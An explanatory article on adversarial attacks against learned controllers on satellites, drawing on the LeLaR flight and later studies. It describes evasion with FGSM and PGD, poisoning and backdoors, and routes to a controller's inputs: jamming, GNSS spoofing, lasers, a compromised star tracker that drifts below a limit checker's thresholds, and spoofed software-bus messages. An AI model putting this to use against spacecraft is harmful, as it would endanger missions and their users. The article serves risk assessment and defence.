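# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning controllers aboard satellites: how they work, why the risk is ranked high, and how to reduce it

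## What a learned controller does on a satellite, and what exposes it to attack

A few satellites have carried a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into commands, such as how hard to drive a wheel that turns the spacecraft. Designers have proposed similar networks for choosing radio frequencies and scheduling antenna beams. An adversarial attack on such a controller is an attempt to make it issue a wrong command, either by falsifying the readings it receives or by tampering with its training. Researchers have studied these attacks at length on image classifiers and other software on the ground, but far less on spacecraft. In February 2026, Shigol, Peled and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel published *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, which gives "onboard control models exposed to adversarial inference" as an example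 of a high-risk combination and prioritises it for further study.

An onboard control model is a trained model that runs on the satellite and whose output goes directly to the satellite's equipment as a command. A network that finds ships in images and sends operators a list of them does not qualify, even if it runs in orbit, because a person or another program still decides what to do with the list.

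### The satellite and its control loop

Engineers divide a satellite system into the spacecraft, the ground segment and the users' terminals. The ground segment consists of the ground stations, mission control centres and data-processing centres that send commands up and receive data. The spacecraft has two parts, the payload and the bus. The payload is the equipment that does the mission's work, such as a camera, a scientific instrument or a communications package. The bus keeps the satellite running, pointed and under command. It includes the power supply, the radio link for commands and status reports, the attitude control system, and the command and data handling system, which is the set of processors, memory and data connections through which everything else communicates. The attitude control system keeps or changes the satellite's attitude, the direction in which it points. Cameras,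 antennas and often solar panels depend on that direction, so if attitude control fails, the satellite can lose the use of its payload, its radio link or its power.

Attitude control runs as a loop. Sensors take measurements, such as the satellite's rotation rate, and estimation software combines them into an estimate of the current attitude. A controller compares the estimate with the target and computes a correction, which actuators carry out. The usual actuator is the reaction wheel, a motor-driven flywheel. When the motor speeds the wheel up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Many small satellites also have magnetorquers, coils that push weakly against the Earth's magnetic field. The loop then repeats with new measurements, which reflect the last command.

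The deciding step is a function, and in machine learning its name is the policy:

a = π(o)

Here o is the observation, the list of numbers that the controller receives at each step (sensor readings, estimates, past commands), a is the action, and π is the rule that maps one to the other. In a conventional controller π is a line or two of algebra. A proportional-derivative (PD) controller, the common choice on small satellites, has roughly the form

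torque = −P × (attitude error) − D × (rotation rate)

where P and D are fixed gains that an engineer picks. The first term works like a spring that pulls towards the target and the second like a damper. In a learned controller, π is a neural network with thousands of weights, none of which has a meaning that an engineer can read off.

A learned controller and a PD controller both act on whatever numbers they receive, so a false gyroscope reading can mislead either one. But an engineer can work out from the PD controller's formula what a given false reading will do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (Fabisch, Laux and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who certify flight software can audit conventional control laws through formal analysis and exhaustive simulation of well-defined corner cases, but that a formal proof that a deep network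 is stable across its whole range of states is infeasible.

### LeLaR, a learned controller that flew

The best-documented example is LeLaR (from the German for "learning attitude control"), a network that a team at the University of Würzburg tested on the InnoCube nanosatellite on 30 October 2025. InnoCube weighs 4.2 kg and has orbited at an altitude of about 520 km since January 2025. The team wanted to reduce engineering effort, since tuning a conventional attitude controller by hand sometimes takes months or years, according to the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025).

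Once a second, the network described in *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) takes in 39 numbers, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

| Input | Count | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude error, now and one step earlier | 8 | Gyroscope readings, added up over time |
| Rotation-rate error, now and one step earlier | 6 | Gyroscope |
| Last wheel command carried out | 3 | The controller's own previous output |
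| Wheel speeds, now and one step earlier | 6 | Wheel-speed measurement |
| Wheel-speed error, now and one step earlier | 6 | Wheel-speed measurement and a target speed |
| Magnetic field direction and size, now and one step earlier | 6 | Magnetometer |
| Cross product of wheel speeds and magnetic field | 3 | Wheel-speed measurement and magnetometer |
| Magnetic field strength | 1 | Magnetometer |

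At each step, the software writes the attitude error as a quaternion, a standard four-number encoding of a rotation. The network receives two consecutive states and the command between them so that it can infer from the difference between the states how the satellite is responding. It returns three torque commands, one for each reaction wheel.

None of this needs much computing power. The attitude-control computer is a 40 MHz microcontroller with 256 kB of memory, and one pass through the network takes about 38 milliseconds of the one-second cycle. The wheel network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, or about 11,000 weights if all 39 inputs feed it. The satellite stores the weights in a file of about 105 kB in flash storage, and operators can keep several of these files on board and switch between them by command.

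The version that flew controlled only the wheels. The original design had six outputs, three for the wheels and three for the magnetorquers, which were meant to remove the momentum that builds up in the wheels. The team left out the magnetorquers because removing that momentum takes more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes), and in the early tests they could run the controller only during passes over a ground station, which lasted 12 minutes at most.

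InnoCube's sun sensors went unused. The attitude came entirely from integrating the gyroscope's rotation rates, starting from a value that the operators set before the manoeuvre, so it carried no information about where the satellite was pointing in absolute terms. Djebko and colleagues report no similar cut to the magnetometer inputs. Ten of the 39 inputs depend on the magnetometer, and they presumably still reached the network in orbit, although a controller that drives only wheels needs them much less than one that drives magnetorquers. A network can respond to an input that its task hardly requires, so surplus inputs are worth considering when assessing what an attacker might tamper with.

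#### Training

The team trained LeLaR entirely in simulation, using deep reinforcement learning (DRL). In DRL, a neural network learns by trial and error. It produces an action, the simulator computes the result, and a reward function scores it. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. LeLaR's reward was highest when the simulated satellite was within about one degree of its target, smaller while it was approaching, and negative when it overshot or drifted away. After launch, the InnoCube operators tightened the safety limits, and the team trained the network further with added penalties for fast rotation and abrupt changes of torque. This second round ran for a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years at one decision per second.

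A network trained in one exact simulation tends to fail when reality differs from it. The standard remedy is to vary the simulation at random. Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15 per cent per axis, shifted the orbit, and added sensor noise with a spread somewhat larger than they had measured on an engineering model in a vacuum chamber. All of this variation was random, and random draws will rarely produce the combination of errors that does the most harm, which is the one an attacker would look for.

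#### Results in orbit

On 30 October 2025 the network started with the satellite about 149 degrees from the commanded attitude and still rotating. It brought all three axes to within one degree after 114 seconds and held them there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording. It did this even though the team had capped the applied wheel torque at about a seventh of what the network could use in training.

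In December, the team compared the retrained network with InnoCube's own PD controller. The first test had seven manoeuvres, the last six of which were the same 120-degree turn. The network settled within one degree on all seven, taking between 44 and 96 seconds, while the PD controller settled on three. In a second test with six different turns, the network settled on all six and the PD controller on two. The PD controller reached all its targets only when the team loosened the criterion to 1.8 degrees in the first test and 2 degrees in the second.

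This is weaker evidence for learned control than the scores suggest. The mission never needed one-degree pointing, since its tightest requirement was 17 degrees. Nobody had tuned the PD controller for high performance, and Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference, not a fair competitor. When the PD controller did settle in the repeated turns, it took 66 to 74 seconds, no slower than the network, and its commands were smoother.

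The network kept working despite several hardware problems that were absent from the simulation. The wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after power-on, and they responded poorly near zero speed. The measured wheel speed could also jump by more than 150 revolutions per minute when the actual speed had not. The repeated turns took longer than the 36 to 38 seconds they had taken in simulation, but the network still reached its targets, and the Safety Cage, a monitor that can switch the controller off, never intervened. LeLaR therefore tolerated some false inputs, but these came from accidental hardware errors and are poor evidence that it would tolerate errors chosen by an attacker.

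The team measured the controller's accuracy with the same gyroscope that gave the controller its input. Had the gyroscope drifted, the satellite would have turned away from its target while the recorded error stayed near zero. Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that the true accuracy is hard to determine without an external reference. This is a modest limitation for a demonstration, but it is also a security weakness, because nothing else in the control loop would have revealed a false gyroscope reading.

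### What else has flown

Before LeLaR, the HOPAS project tried to put a learned attitude controller on OPS-SAT, a small satellite that the European Space Agency (ESA) ran as a test bed. Its network would have added corrections to the output of a conventional controller. According to Djebko and colleagues, the full closed loop with the network in it was tested only in simulation and on the ground.

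The first reported flight of such a controller took place inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory used reinforcement learning to control Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the station, as *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes. *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network replaced the robot's standard control of both attitude and movement. The test shows that a policy trained on the ground can work in weightlessness. However, Astrobee is not a satellite, and a mistake inside a crewed cabin is easier to recover from than one in open orbit.

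A second satellite followed in 2026. On 28 July, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, AFRL (2026), announced that a neural network had controlled a satellite bus in orbit. According to the caption to AFRL's *AI in Space*, the network directly commanded the spacecraft's orientation. AFRL had trained it by reinforcement learning and tested it in simulation and in the laboratory before uploading it. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) reports that the satellite reached its target orientation within a single orbit, while two safety monitors logged the actions they would have taken but could not intervene. LeLaR's flight came nine months before the announcement, so Infobae is wrong to call this the first time an AI system took direct control of an essential spacecraft function. Space Connect, an Australian trade outlet, cautioned that considerable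 testing remains.

A third case is harder to classify. *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (SatNews, 2026) reports that the two companies validated an "AI pilot" aboard a satellite in low Earth orbit in August 2026. The flight counts as onboard learned control only if a learned network sent commands to the bus, and the term "AI pilot" could also describe a network that only planned and advised.

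Everything else is simulation or ground testing. Two applications that come up repeatedly in the risk assessment are anti-jamming, in which a network picks frequencies or routes to escape deliberate radio interference, and beam hopping, in which it decides from moment to moment which areas on the ground get the satellite's limited number of beams. Shigol and colleagues describe the anti-jamming work as experimental and found no in-orbit deployment of learned beam hopping. They say that learned models for planning manoeuvres and observations run mainly on the ground. Those models send their output through the ordinary command link and are not onboard control models.

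Recent simulations of learned controllers for spacecraft motion have had mixed results. El-Dalahmeh, Jabbarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Control of Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Attitude Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that a learned controller had lower pointing errors than a PD controller when a reaction wheel stopped responding. Fabisch and colleagues found that a learned controller for re-entry matched conventional ones under normal conditions but coped too poorly with conditions outside its training, so they had to vary the training deliberately. They prefer a hybrid in which the network only adjusts a conventional controller.

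Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, trained a network that captured its target in about 79 per cent of simulated dockings. A standard optimal controller captured the target every time but broke operational limits on a third of all steps. The network's overall violation rate was a third of the controller's. Their design would fly as a single network with no supervising monitor.

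Very few satellites are therefore at risk today. Only two are known from published work to have flown learned attitude control, and both were experiments. How worrying attacks are depends on the designs now in simulation and how many of them reach orbit.

### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes a deployed model's inputs so that it gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. In the notation above, the controller computes π(o + δ) instead of π(o), where δ is the attacker's change. Researchers usually limit the size of δ to a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and study how much damage an attack can do within that limit. For image classifiers, they measure damage in wrong labels. For a controller, the equivalent of a wrong label is a torque of the wrong size or in the wrong direction. Each torque also affects what the controller observes next, so errors can accumulate or cancel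 over successive steps, which cannot happen with a single misread image.

A poisoning attack corrupts the training or retraining of a model so that it later behaves wrongly. LeLaR learned in a simulator, so an attacker would have had to tamper with the simulator, the sensor measurements behind its noise model, or the reward function. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that plants behaviour which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a backdoored attitude controller could pass every test and misbehave only when the wheel speeds took on a certain pattern.

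Model extraction means building a working copy of a model by watching its inputs and outputs. It doesn't harm the satellite directly, but an attacker with a copy can search for damaging inputs at leisure on the ground. Extraction can help a black-box attacker, who sees at most the inputs and outputs, while a white-box attacker already knows the model's internals and doesn't need a copy. For LeLaR, some of the data needed for extraction is public because the team released telemetry from the manoeuvres for other researchers, though it has only one sample every two seconds and so misses every other decision.

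Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. It is a serious concern for models trained on medical files but would reveal little about a controller trained on simulated turns. Shigol and colleagues note that such attacks rarely affect satellite operations directly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attacks by whether the attacker wants to damage integrity, availability or privacy, and Shigol and colleagues use the same three categories. Integrity means that the model's outputs are correct, and it is the usual target of evasion and of most poisoning. Availability means that the model delivers a usable output when the system needs one. An attacker can threaten it by feeding the model inputs that take very long to process. LeLaR is not very vulnerable to this, because its network does the same amount of arithmetic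 on any input and finishes with most of the second to spare. Privacy covers secrets about the model or its data, which attackers target through extraction and membership inference. For a controller, a loss of integrity can also become a loss of availability, because a few wrong torques that set a satellite tumbling may end its service.

The phrase "adversarial inference" in the risk assessment has two possible meanings. Machine-learning engineers call running a trained model "inference", so the phrase can refer to attacks on a model while it is running, which is close to evasion. It can also refer to an adversary who infers things about the model, as in membership inference. Shigol and colleagues do not define the phrase, but attacks on the running model are the more natural reading, because elsewhere in the assessment they mostly use "inference" to mean running a model, and they rank threats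 to integrity well above threats to privacy.

On that reading, a model is exposed to adversarial inference if an attacker can influence its inputs. Exposure is a weaker condition than vulnerability, because an exposed controller may still respond sensibly to every input the attacker can produce.

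## How an attacker could reach the controller's inputs

Each number in a controller's observation starts as something physical, such as starlight, a radio wave or the spin of a wheel. A sensor measures it, a processor inside the component turns the measurement into a message, and the flight computer passes the message to the estimation software and the network. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. Interference from outside the satellite is usually coarse because distance and geometry limit the attacker's precision. An attacker inside the satellite can choose exact values, but must first gain access to its hardware or software.

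There is no confirmed case of anyone doing this to a satellite's machine-learning model. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 200 publicly reported satellite incidents since 1962 and classes adversarial machine learning as a prospective threat, separate from the kinds of attack that have occurred. Attackers already use some of the same routes for simpler purposes. Interference with satellite navigation and break-ins at ground facilities are both increasing.

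A single sensor usually feeds several inputs. In LeLaR, 14 of the 39 inputs depend on the gyroscope, 15 on the measured wheel speeds and 10 on the magnetometer, with three of them depending on both wheel speed and magnetic field. An attacker who falsifies one sensor therefore changes many inputs at once, but only in combinations that the software could have computed from a single reading. Falsifying a wheel's measured speed, for example, shifts both the wheel-speed input and the wheel-speed error. The usual perturbation budget lets each input change independently, but only an attacker who can alter the finished observation inside the flight computer has that much freedom.

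### Radio signals that the model measures

An anti-jamming model is the easiest to reach, because the attacker's own transmissions are part of what it measures. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) studies a transmitter and receiver that learn to choose their power, modulation and channel. One version uses a deep Q-network, which takes received power as input and estimates the long-run reward of each available action. The jammer in the study listens for transmissions, jams the ones it detects, and changes its channels and detection thresholds over time. The study concerns radio links in general, but a satellite model that used received power as input would be open to the same influence.

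The attacker needs a transmitter that the receiving antenna can pick up, but doesn't need access to the satellite. The attacker can make a free channel look busy by transmitting on it. Making a busy channel look free is much harder, because the attacker would have to remove power that someone else is sending. The main limits are the transmitter's power, its distance and the direction in which the antenna is sensitive. Time is also a limit in low orbit, because a satellite there stays in view of one ground site for only minutes, while a geostationary satellite stays in view permanently.

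An attacker could reach beam-control models in a similar way if the models take signal quality as an input. Shigol and colleagues rate both jamming and spoofing as highly relevant to beam hopping. If a model also takes in the demand that users' terminals report, an attacker who controls some terminals could make them report demand that doesn't exist.

An attacker who can do this can also simply jam the link. An adversarial attack is worthwhile only if the model's reaction does more harm than the interference alone, for instance if a weak signal on one channel makes the satellite stop using several good channels.

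### False satellite-navigation signals

Most satellites in low Earth orbit get their position, velocity and time from a receiver for a global navigation satellite system (GNSS) such as GPS. An attacker can jam the receiver so that it loses its fix, or spoof it with imitation signals so that it computes a false one. A satellite needs its position to point at a place on the ground. At InnoCube's altitude of about 520 km, a sideways position error of 10 km changes the calculated direction to a point directly below by about 1.1 degrees. An attitude controller doesn't need the satellite's position to hold a fixed direction in space, and LeLaR's observation contains neither position nor time.

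GNSS signals are so weak at the Earth's surface that a ground transmitter can easily drown them out nearby. A satellite is harder to jam from the ground because its GNSS antenna normally faces away from the Earth, towards the higher orbits of the navigation satellites. *Complexity-Scalable Direct Geolocation and Cancellation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers* (Pojani, Tegedor and colleagues, 2026) notes that distance from the ground also protects reception through such an antenna, but reports that receivers in low orbit still perform measurably worse as they pass over jammers.

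Pojani and colleagues used the small satellite OPS-SAT PRETTY to record jammers from orbit during Jammertest 2025, an open-air exercise in Norway. After removing the powerful test jammer's signal from the recordings, they found weaker, more distant emissions and traced them to regions known for persistent interference. Signals from the ground therefore reach low orbit, but the antennas in this experiment faced the Earth because they were originally meant to pick up navigation signals reflected from its surface.

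Spoofing signals, which imitate genuine GNSS signals, can also reach low orbit from the ground. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (Clements, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled test in which a receiver in low orbit captured spoofing signals from a known ground station. The station transmitted outside the GNSS bands, and the aim was to locate the transmitter, so the test doesn't show that a satellite would have accepted a false position. Deceiving a satellite is probably much harder than reaching it with a signal. A satellite in low orbit moves at more than 7 km per second, so signals meant to fool aircraft or ships would arrive with frequency shifts that don't match its motion. The attacker would have to tailor the signals to that satellite's orbit and also overpower the genuine ones.

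### Light and magnetic fields

Researchers have shown on the ground that physical signals can control what a sensor reports. Modulated light can put false objects into a camera's view, and sound at the right frequency can shift the readings of a small gyroscope. *Space System Threat Models Must Account for Satellite Sensor Spoofing* (Cyr, Long and colleagues, 2023) argues that satellites are open to the same kind of attack, mainly by laser. This position paper estimates how sophisticated an attack on each sensor would have to be, but reports no tests on satellites or satellite hardware.

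Sun sensors rank as moderately difficult to attack. A typical one has several light-sensitive elements facing different ways and compares their signals to work out the direction of the Sun. A laser that adds light to one element shifts the computed direction, but it has to be strong enough to matter alongside direct sunlight, which delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre.

Cyr and colleagues rate star trackers as harder to spoof than sun sensors. A star tracker is a camera whose software matches the stars in view against a catalogue. Disturbing one takes far less light than disturbing a sun sensor, but usually only causes a fault, which the satellite can respond to. To make the tracker report a chosen false attitude, the attacker would have to create a pattern that the software accepts as stars, perhaps by exploiting lens flare or the way the camera reads out its image row by row.

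They also rate gyroscopes as hard to spoof. The best-known attack on small gyroscopes uses sound, which cannot travel through the vacuum of space, and there has been little research into using light instead.

Several limits apply to all of these laser attacks:

- **Range.** Demonstrations of sensor spoofing on the ground have worked only at distances under 100 metres. At long range, a laser beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance. Cyr and colleagues cite research in which an 8 kW laser jammed a satellite's photodetectors from 5 km away, but jamming needs much less control than spoofing does.
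- **Line of sight.** The beam has to strike the sensor itself. The Earth or the satellite's own body may be in the way, and a star tracker normally faces away from the Earth.
- **Aiming.** A narrow beam is more intense but harder to keep on a target that crosses the sky in minutes.
- **Modulation.** Spoofing requires precise changes in brightness over time, which high-power lasers are poorly suited to produce.
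- **Atmosphere.** Air scatters and absorbs the light, and turbulence makes the intensity at the satellite vary at random.

These limits would have protected LeLaR from laser attacks almost entirely. InnoCube's gyroscope and magnetometer sit on a circuit board inside an enclosure. Its sun sensors are on the outside, but the experiment did not use them.

Magnetometers are better protected, because the field of a magnet or coil falls with the cube of the distance. According to Djebko and colleagues, each of InnoCube's magnetorquers has a magnetic strength of about 0.35 ampere square metres. The standard formula gives a field of about 70 microtesla at 10 centimetres along the coil's axis, which is more than the Earth's field in low orbit. At 10 metres the field would be a million times weaker and indistinguishable from the sensor's noise. Magnetic spoofing is therefore only realistic from on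 board or from something almost touching the satellite, and a magnetorquer that follows the wrong commands is the obvious source.

### A component that reports false data

Satellite builders buy many star trackers, reaction wheels and other units as finished products, each with its own processor and software that the buyer often cannot inspect. *The Compromised Satellite Peripheral Dilemma* (McAmis, Willison and colleagues, 2026) tested what one compromised unit could do to a satellite. In its main scenario, an attacker uses the supply chain to alter a star tracker's software before launch. The tracker still measures the true attitude, so the altered software can base its false readings on the true values, which a merely faulty tracker would not do.

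The team ran NASA's core Flight System (cFS), an open-source framework for flight software, on a Linux computer and connected it to Basilisk, the simulator that LeLaR's developers used for training. The simulated satellite had either one star tracker or three, and a conventional control algorithm set the wheel torques once a second. Without an attack, the satellite settled on a new attitude within 30 seconds. A program called the limit checker monitored the trackers and could switch one off if its readings changed too much or too little between steps. The team first worked out which limits an uncompromised tracker would not exceed. They then started a turn, launched an attack partway through and added up the pointing error over time.

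In the data attack, the compromised tracker reported an attitude that drifted steadily at a rate halfway between the two limits, so the limit checker never triggered. In the timing attack, the tracker sent correct readings but delayed them and sent them in bursts.

| Test | Accumulated pointing error (radian-seconds) |
|---|---|
| No attack, one or three trackers | 5.1 |
| Data attack, only tracker dishonest | 161 to 230 |
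| Data attack, one tracker of three dishonest | 74 to 157 |
| Timing attack, only tracker dishonest, limit checker not triggered | 5.6 (bursts of two) or 38.6 (bursts of three) |
| Timing attack, one tracker of three dishonest | 5.2 |

The satellite failed to reach its target in every data attack, even with two honest trackers on board. Tighter limits did not help in the three-tracker tests, where the error was above 150 with the two strictest upper limits and between 74 and 110 with the two loosest. With very strict settings, the limit checker shut down honest trackers and the turn failed even when there was no attack.

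The attack on three trackers succeeded against a system that combined their readings without checking whether they agreed. McAmis and colleagues concede that comparing the trackers with one another could have caught it, as long as only one was compromised. With two uncompromised trackers present, the timing attack lengthened the turn by only about 3.4 per cent. McAmis and colleagues say a delay of that size can sometimes be catastrophic, though few missions would be so sensitive.

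The study did not test a learned controller, but a network in the same position would have received the same bad estimate, because the false attitude enters the loop before the controller. LeLaR had no star tracker and relied on its gyroscope alone. Delayed data might also disrupt LeLaR's controller more than a conventional one, because it compares two consecutive states.

A compromised reaction wheel could report false speeds for itself, which would affect six of LeLaR's 39 inputs, since the 15 that depend on wheel speeds draw on all three wheels. But it could also ignore the torque commands, which would disrupt the pointing without any false inputs to the network. False reports would be useful mainly for hiding the fault or for causing the other wheels to disrupt the pointing.

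### Data altered in software or between satellites

In cFS, programs exchange data over a shared channel, the software bus. Each message carries a label identifying the kind of data it holds, but the bus doesn't check which program sent it. In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) exploited this in NOS3, NASA's simulator for small satellites. They wrote a program that posed as software for a harmless extra component and stayed dormant during testing. Once active, it disabled the star tracker and published false attitude data under the star tracker's label. The ground software displayed the data as genuine, and its logs contained no evidence of the substitution.

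An attacker can therefore falsify a sensor's readings by compromising any unit whose software can publish on the bus. The attacker must know the message formats and how often the flight computer should receive a reading, and must produce values that fit the satellite's orbit. Suppliers usually receive much of this information so that their products can work with the rest of the satellite, and for cFS part of it is public.

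Vanlyssel and colleagues showed that the simulated flight software carried the false messages and that the ground accepted them. They left measuring the effect on the satellite's pointing control to later work. The attack assumes an insider or someone with similar access, and they did not estimate how common such access is.

Even an attacker who can write any value to the controller's inputs has reason to keep the changes small. According to *Spoofing*, an entry in SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attack techniques against spacecraft, small, consistent errors can lead estimation software to a wrong result, while sudden jumps can trigger a fault response. How far an attacker can change the inputs in practice by this route depends on what the satellite's checks let through, and hardly at all on physics.

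An attacker could also reach a model's inputs through the links between satellites. Satellites in formation may send each other their positions, and those in a communications network may share traffic levels or the state of their links. An attacker who alters these messages, or records them and replays them later, can feed a model false or outdated information without touching the satellite's own sensors. Authentication makes this much harder, because the attacker then needs the keys or control of one of the other satellites. There is less public evidence for this route than for attacks through components and flight software.

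Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* that an attacker with enough access to command the satellite directly has little reason to feed its controller false inputs.

### What the attacker can learn about the model

An attacker who can change an input still needs to know which change will do harm. The most direct source of that knowledge is a person or company with legitimate access. Thummala and colleagues expect white-box attacks to come mostly from insiders at the organisation that owns or develops the spacecraft, or from people who break into its computers or its suppliers' computers. Developers usually train the model on the ground and load it before launch, so copies and training records exist on ordinary computer systems. If the model comes inside a purchased product, the supplier may know far more about it than the satellite's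 operator.

In a transfer attack, an outsider trains a substitute model, searches it for damaging inputs and tries to use them against the real one. This can succeed because models trained for the same task often have similar weaknesses. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that transfer between DRL agents with different architectures. Thummala and colleagues think spacecraft are becoming more exposed to transfer attacks because developers often train models for standard tasks on similar datasets, and more missions now share open-source flight software such as cFS.

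The argument from shared datasets is stronger than the one from shared flight software, and it applies best to tasks such as recognising objects in images. Satellites that share flight software have the same message formats and programming flaws, which helps an attacker deliver false data, but their neural networks don't necessarily have the same weaknesses. An attitude controller learns from a simulation of one satellite, so its weak points may depend on that satellite's mass and reaction wheels.

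For LeLaR, though, an outsider could build a fairly close substitute without any secret information. Djebko and colleagues published the list of inputs, the size of the network, the reward function, the satellite's moments of inertia and the sensor noise. Basilisk and the training library they modified are openly available. The substitute would have different weights, and nobody has reported whether damaging inputs would carry over from one such network to another.

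An attacker can also copy a policy by watching what it does, and controllers differ most in how visible their actions are. A frequency-hopping agent reveals each choice of channel by transmitting on it, so anyone with a suitable receiver can record its actions. A jammer also knows what it transmitted just before, which is a large part of the agent's input. However, it can only estimate how strong its signal was on arrival, and it cannot see the agent's other inputs. A policy that keeps learning will also drift away from the copy. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) adds a rough prediction of the radio spectrum to a deep Q-network to respond quickly to a jammer whose strategy changes. Such designs assume an opponent who adapts to hit the right channel, which is different from one who chooses inputs to exploit a flaw in the network.

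An attitude controller exposes much less. Its torque commands travel over internal connections, so an observer on the ground could at best see how the satellite turns, not the sensor readings that led to each command. Published or intercepted telemetry can reveal more. LeLaR's public telemetry includes the commanded torques, which an attacker could use with a simulator to check and refine a substitute model.

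### The routes compared

The last column of the table covers what an attacker must know to deliver false data. To choose the most damaging data, the attacker must also know something about the model.

| Route | Attacker's position | Observations affected | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio signals that the model measures | Within range of the receiving antenna | Received power, signal quality; possibly reported demand | Frequencies in use and roughly how strongly the signal arrives |
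| False navigation signals | Within range of a GNSS antenna that usually faces away from the Earth | Position, velocity, time and any pointing direction computed from them | The satellite's orbit and the structure of the genuine signals |
| Laser light | In line of sight of the sensor, on the ground, in the air or in space | Sun direction, attitude from stars or horizon, camera images | The sensor's design and the direction in which it is facing |
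| Magnetic field | On board or almost touching the satellite | Magnetic field direction and strength | Where the magnetometer sits relative to the source |
| Compromised component | In the supply chain before launch | Whatever the component reports, such as attitude or wheel speed, and its timing | The component's interface and the limits that trigger a fault response |
| Altered data in the flight software | Malicious software on board | Potentially any reading on the software bus | Message formats, timing and plausible values |
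| Altered data between satellites | On the link or in control of another satellite | Other satellites' positions, traffic levels, state of the network | Message formats and, on authenticated links, the keys |

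## How a small false input becomes a wrong command

An attacker who can deliver false readings still has to choose them. Random errors tend to cancel out, since some push the command up and others push it down, so the attacker wants a set of small errors that all push it the same way. Standard methods can find such a set for a single decision. The search is harder over a whole manoeuvre, because each command changes the readings the controller receives next.

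### One decision

In an evasion attack on a single decision, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the perturbation budget ε, that

maximises ‖π(o + δ) − π(o)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The first expression is the distance between the false command and the correct one. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single input, so the attacker may change every input at once, each by up to ε. LeLaR's inputs run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.05 would allow changes of up to 2.5 per cent of each input's range. For the attitude-error inputs, a change of 0.05 corresponds to about 5.7 degrees of rotation when the satellite is near its target.

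The best attack is easiest to find when the command is a weighted sum of the inputs. It raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that with n inputs and an average weight of size m, the output changes by εmn. If the signs of the errors were random and the weights similar in size, the typical change would be only about εm√n. Deliberate errors would therefore change the command about six times as much as random ones for 39 inputs, and nearly 400 times as much for an image made up of 150,000 numbers. By this argument, a controller with few inputs should be less fragile than an image classifier.

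A neural network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one over a small enough region. The gradient takes the place of the weights. It lists how much the output changes per unit of change in each input, and standard machine-learning software computes it in one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the signs of the gradient:

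δ = ε · sign(∇ₒ J(o))

Here J is the quantity that the attacker wants to increase, such as the torque that the network commands from one wheel.

FGSM takes a single step of full size, so it can miss if the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇ₒ J(o + δₖ)), −ε, ε)

If an input moves outside the budget, the clip operation returns it to the edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different false images, but nearly all did similar damage. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and even there such a search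 cannot rule out a rare input that does more harm.

With a controller, the starting point also matters because the search can get stuck at δ = 0. If J is the squared distance between the false command and the correct one, J is zero at that point, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and the search never starts. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) avoid this by adding random noise to the steps, and they call the resulting method the maximal action difference attack.

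Researchers disagree about why such small changes work. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to networks' nearly linear behaviour, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test that contradicts this. The networks' response changed slope more often between a real image and its FGSM counterpart than it did in random directions. The attack works either way, but the result suggests that judging a controller by its gradient at the true observation can be misleading, since the response a short distance away may be quite different.

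An attacker who falsifies one sensor cannot choose every input freely. If the software computes the observation o from the measurements m as o = h(m), the attacker searches for a change to m, using the chain rule to compute the gradient through h. The limit on the change is in physical units, such as degrees per second. This attack can be no stronger than one that changes every input freely within the range that the false measurements can produce.

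### From a wrong torque to a turning satellite

A hypothetical satellite has the hardware figures that Djebko and colleagues give for InnoCube. Its moment of inertia about one axis, a measure of how hard it is to turn, is 0.0428 kg m². The wheel on that axis can exert up to 2 mN m of torque and store up to 30 mN m s of angular momentum. In this example, the satellite starts at rest, the wheel stores no momentum and no safety limits apply.

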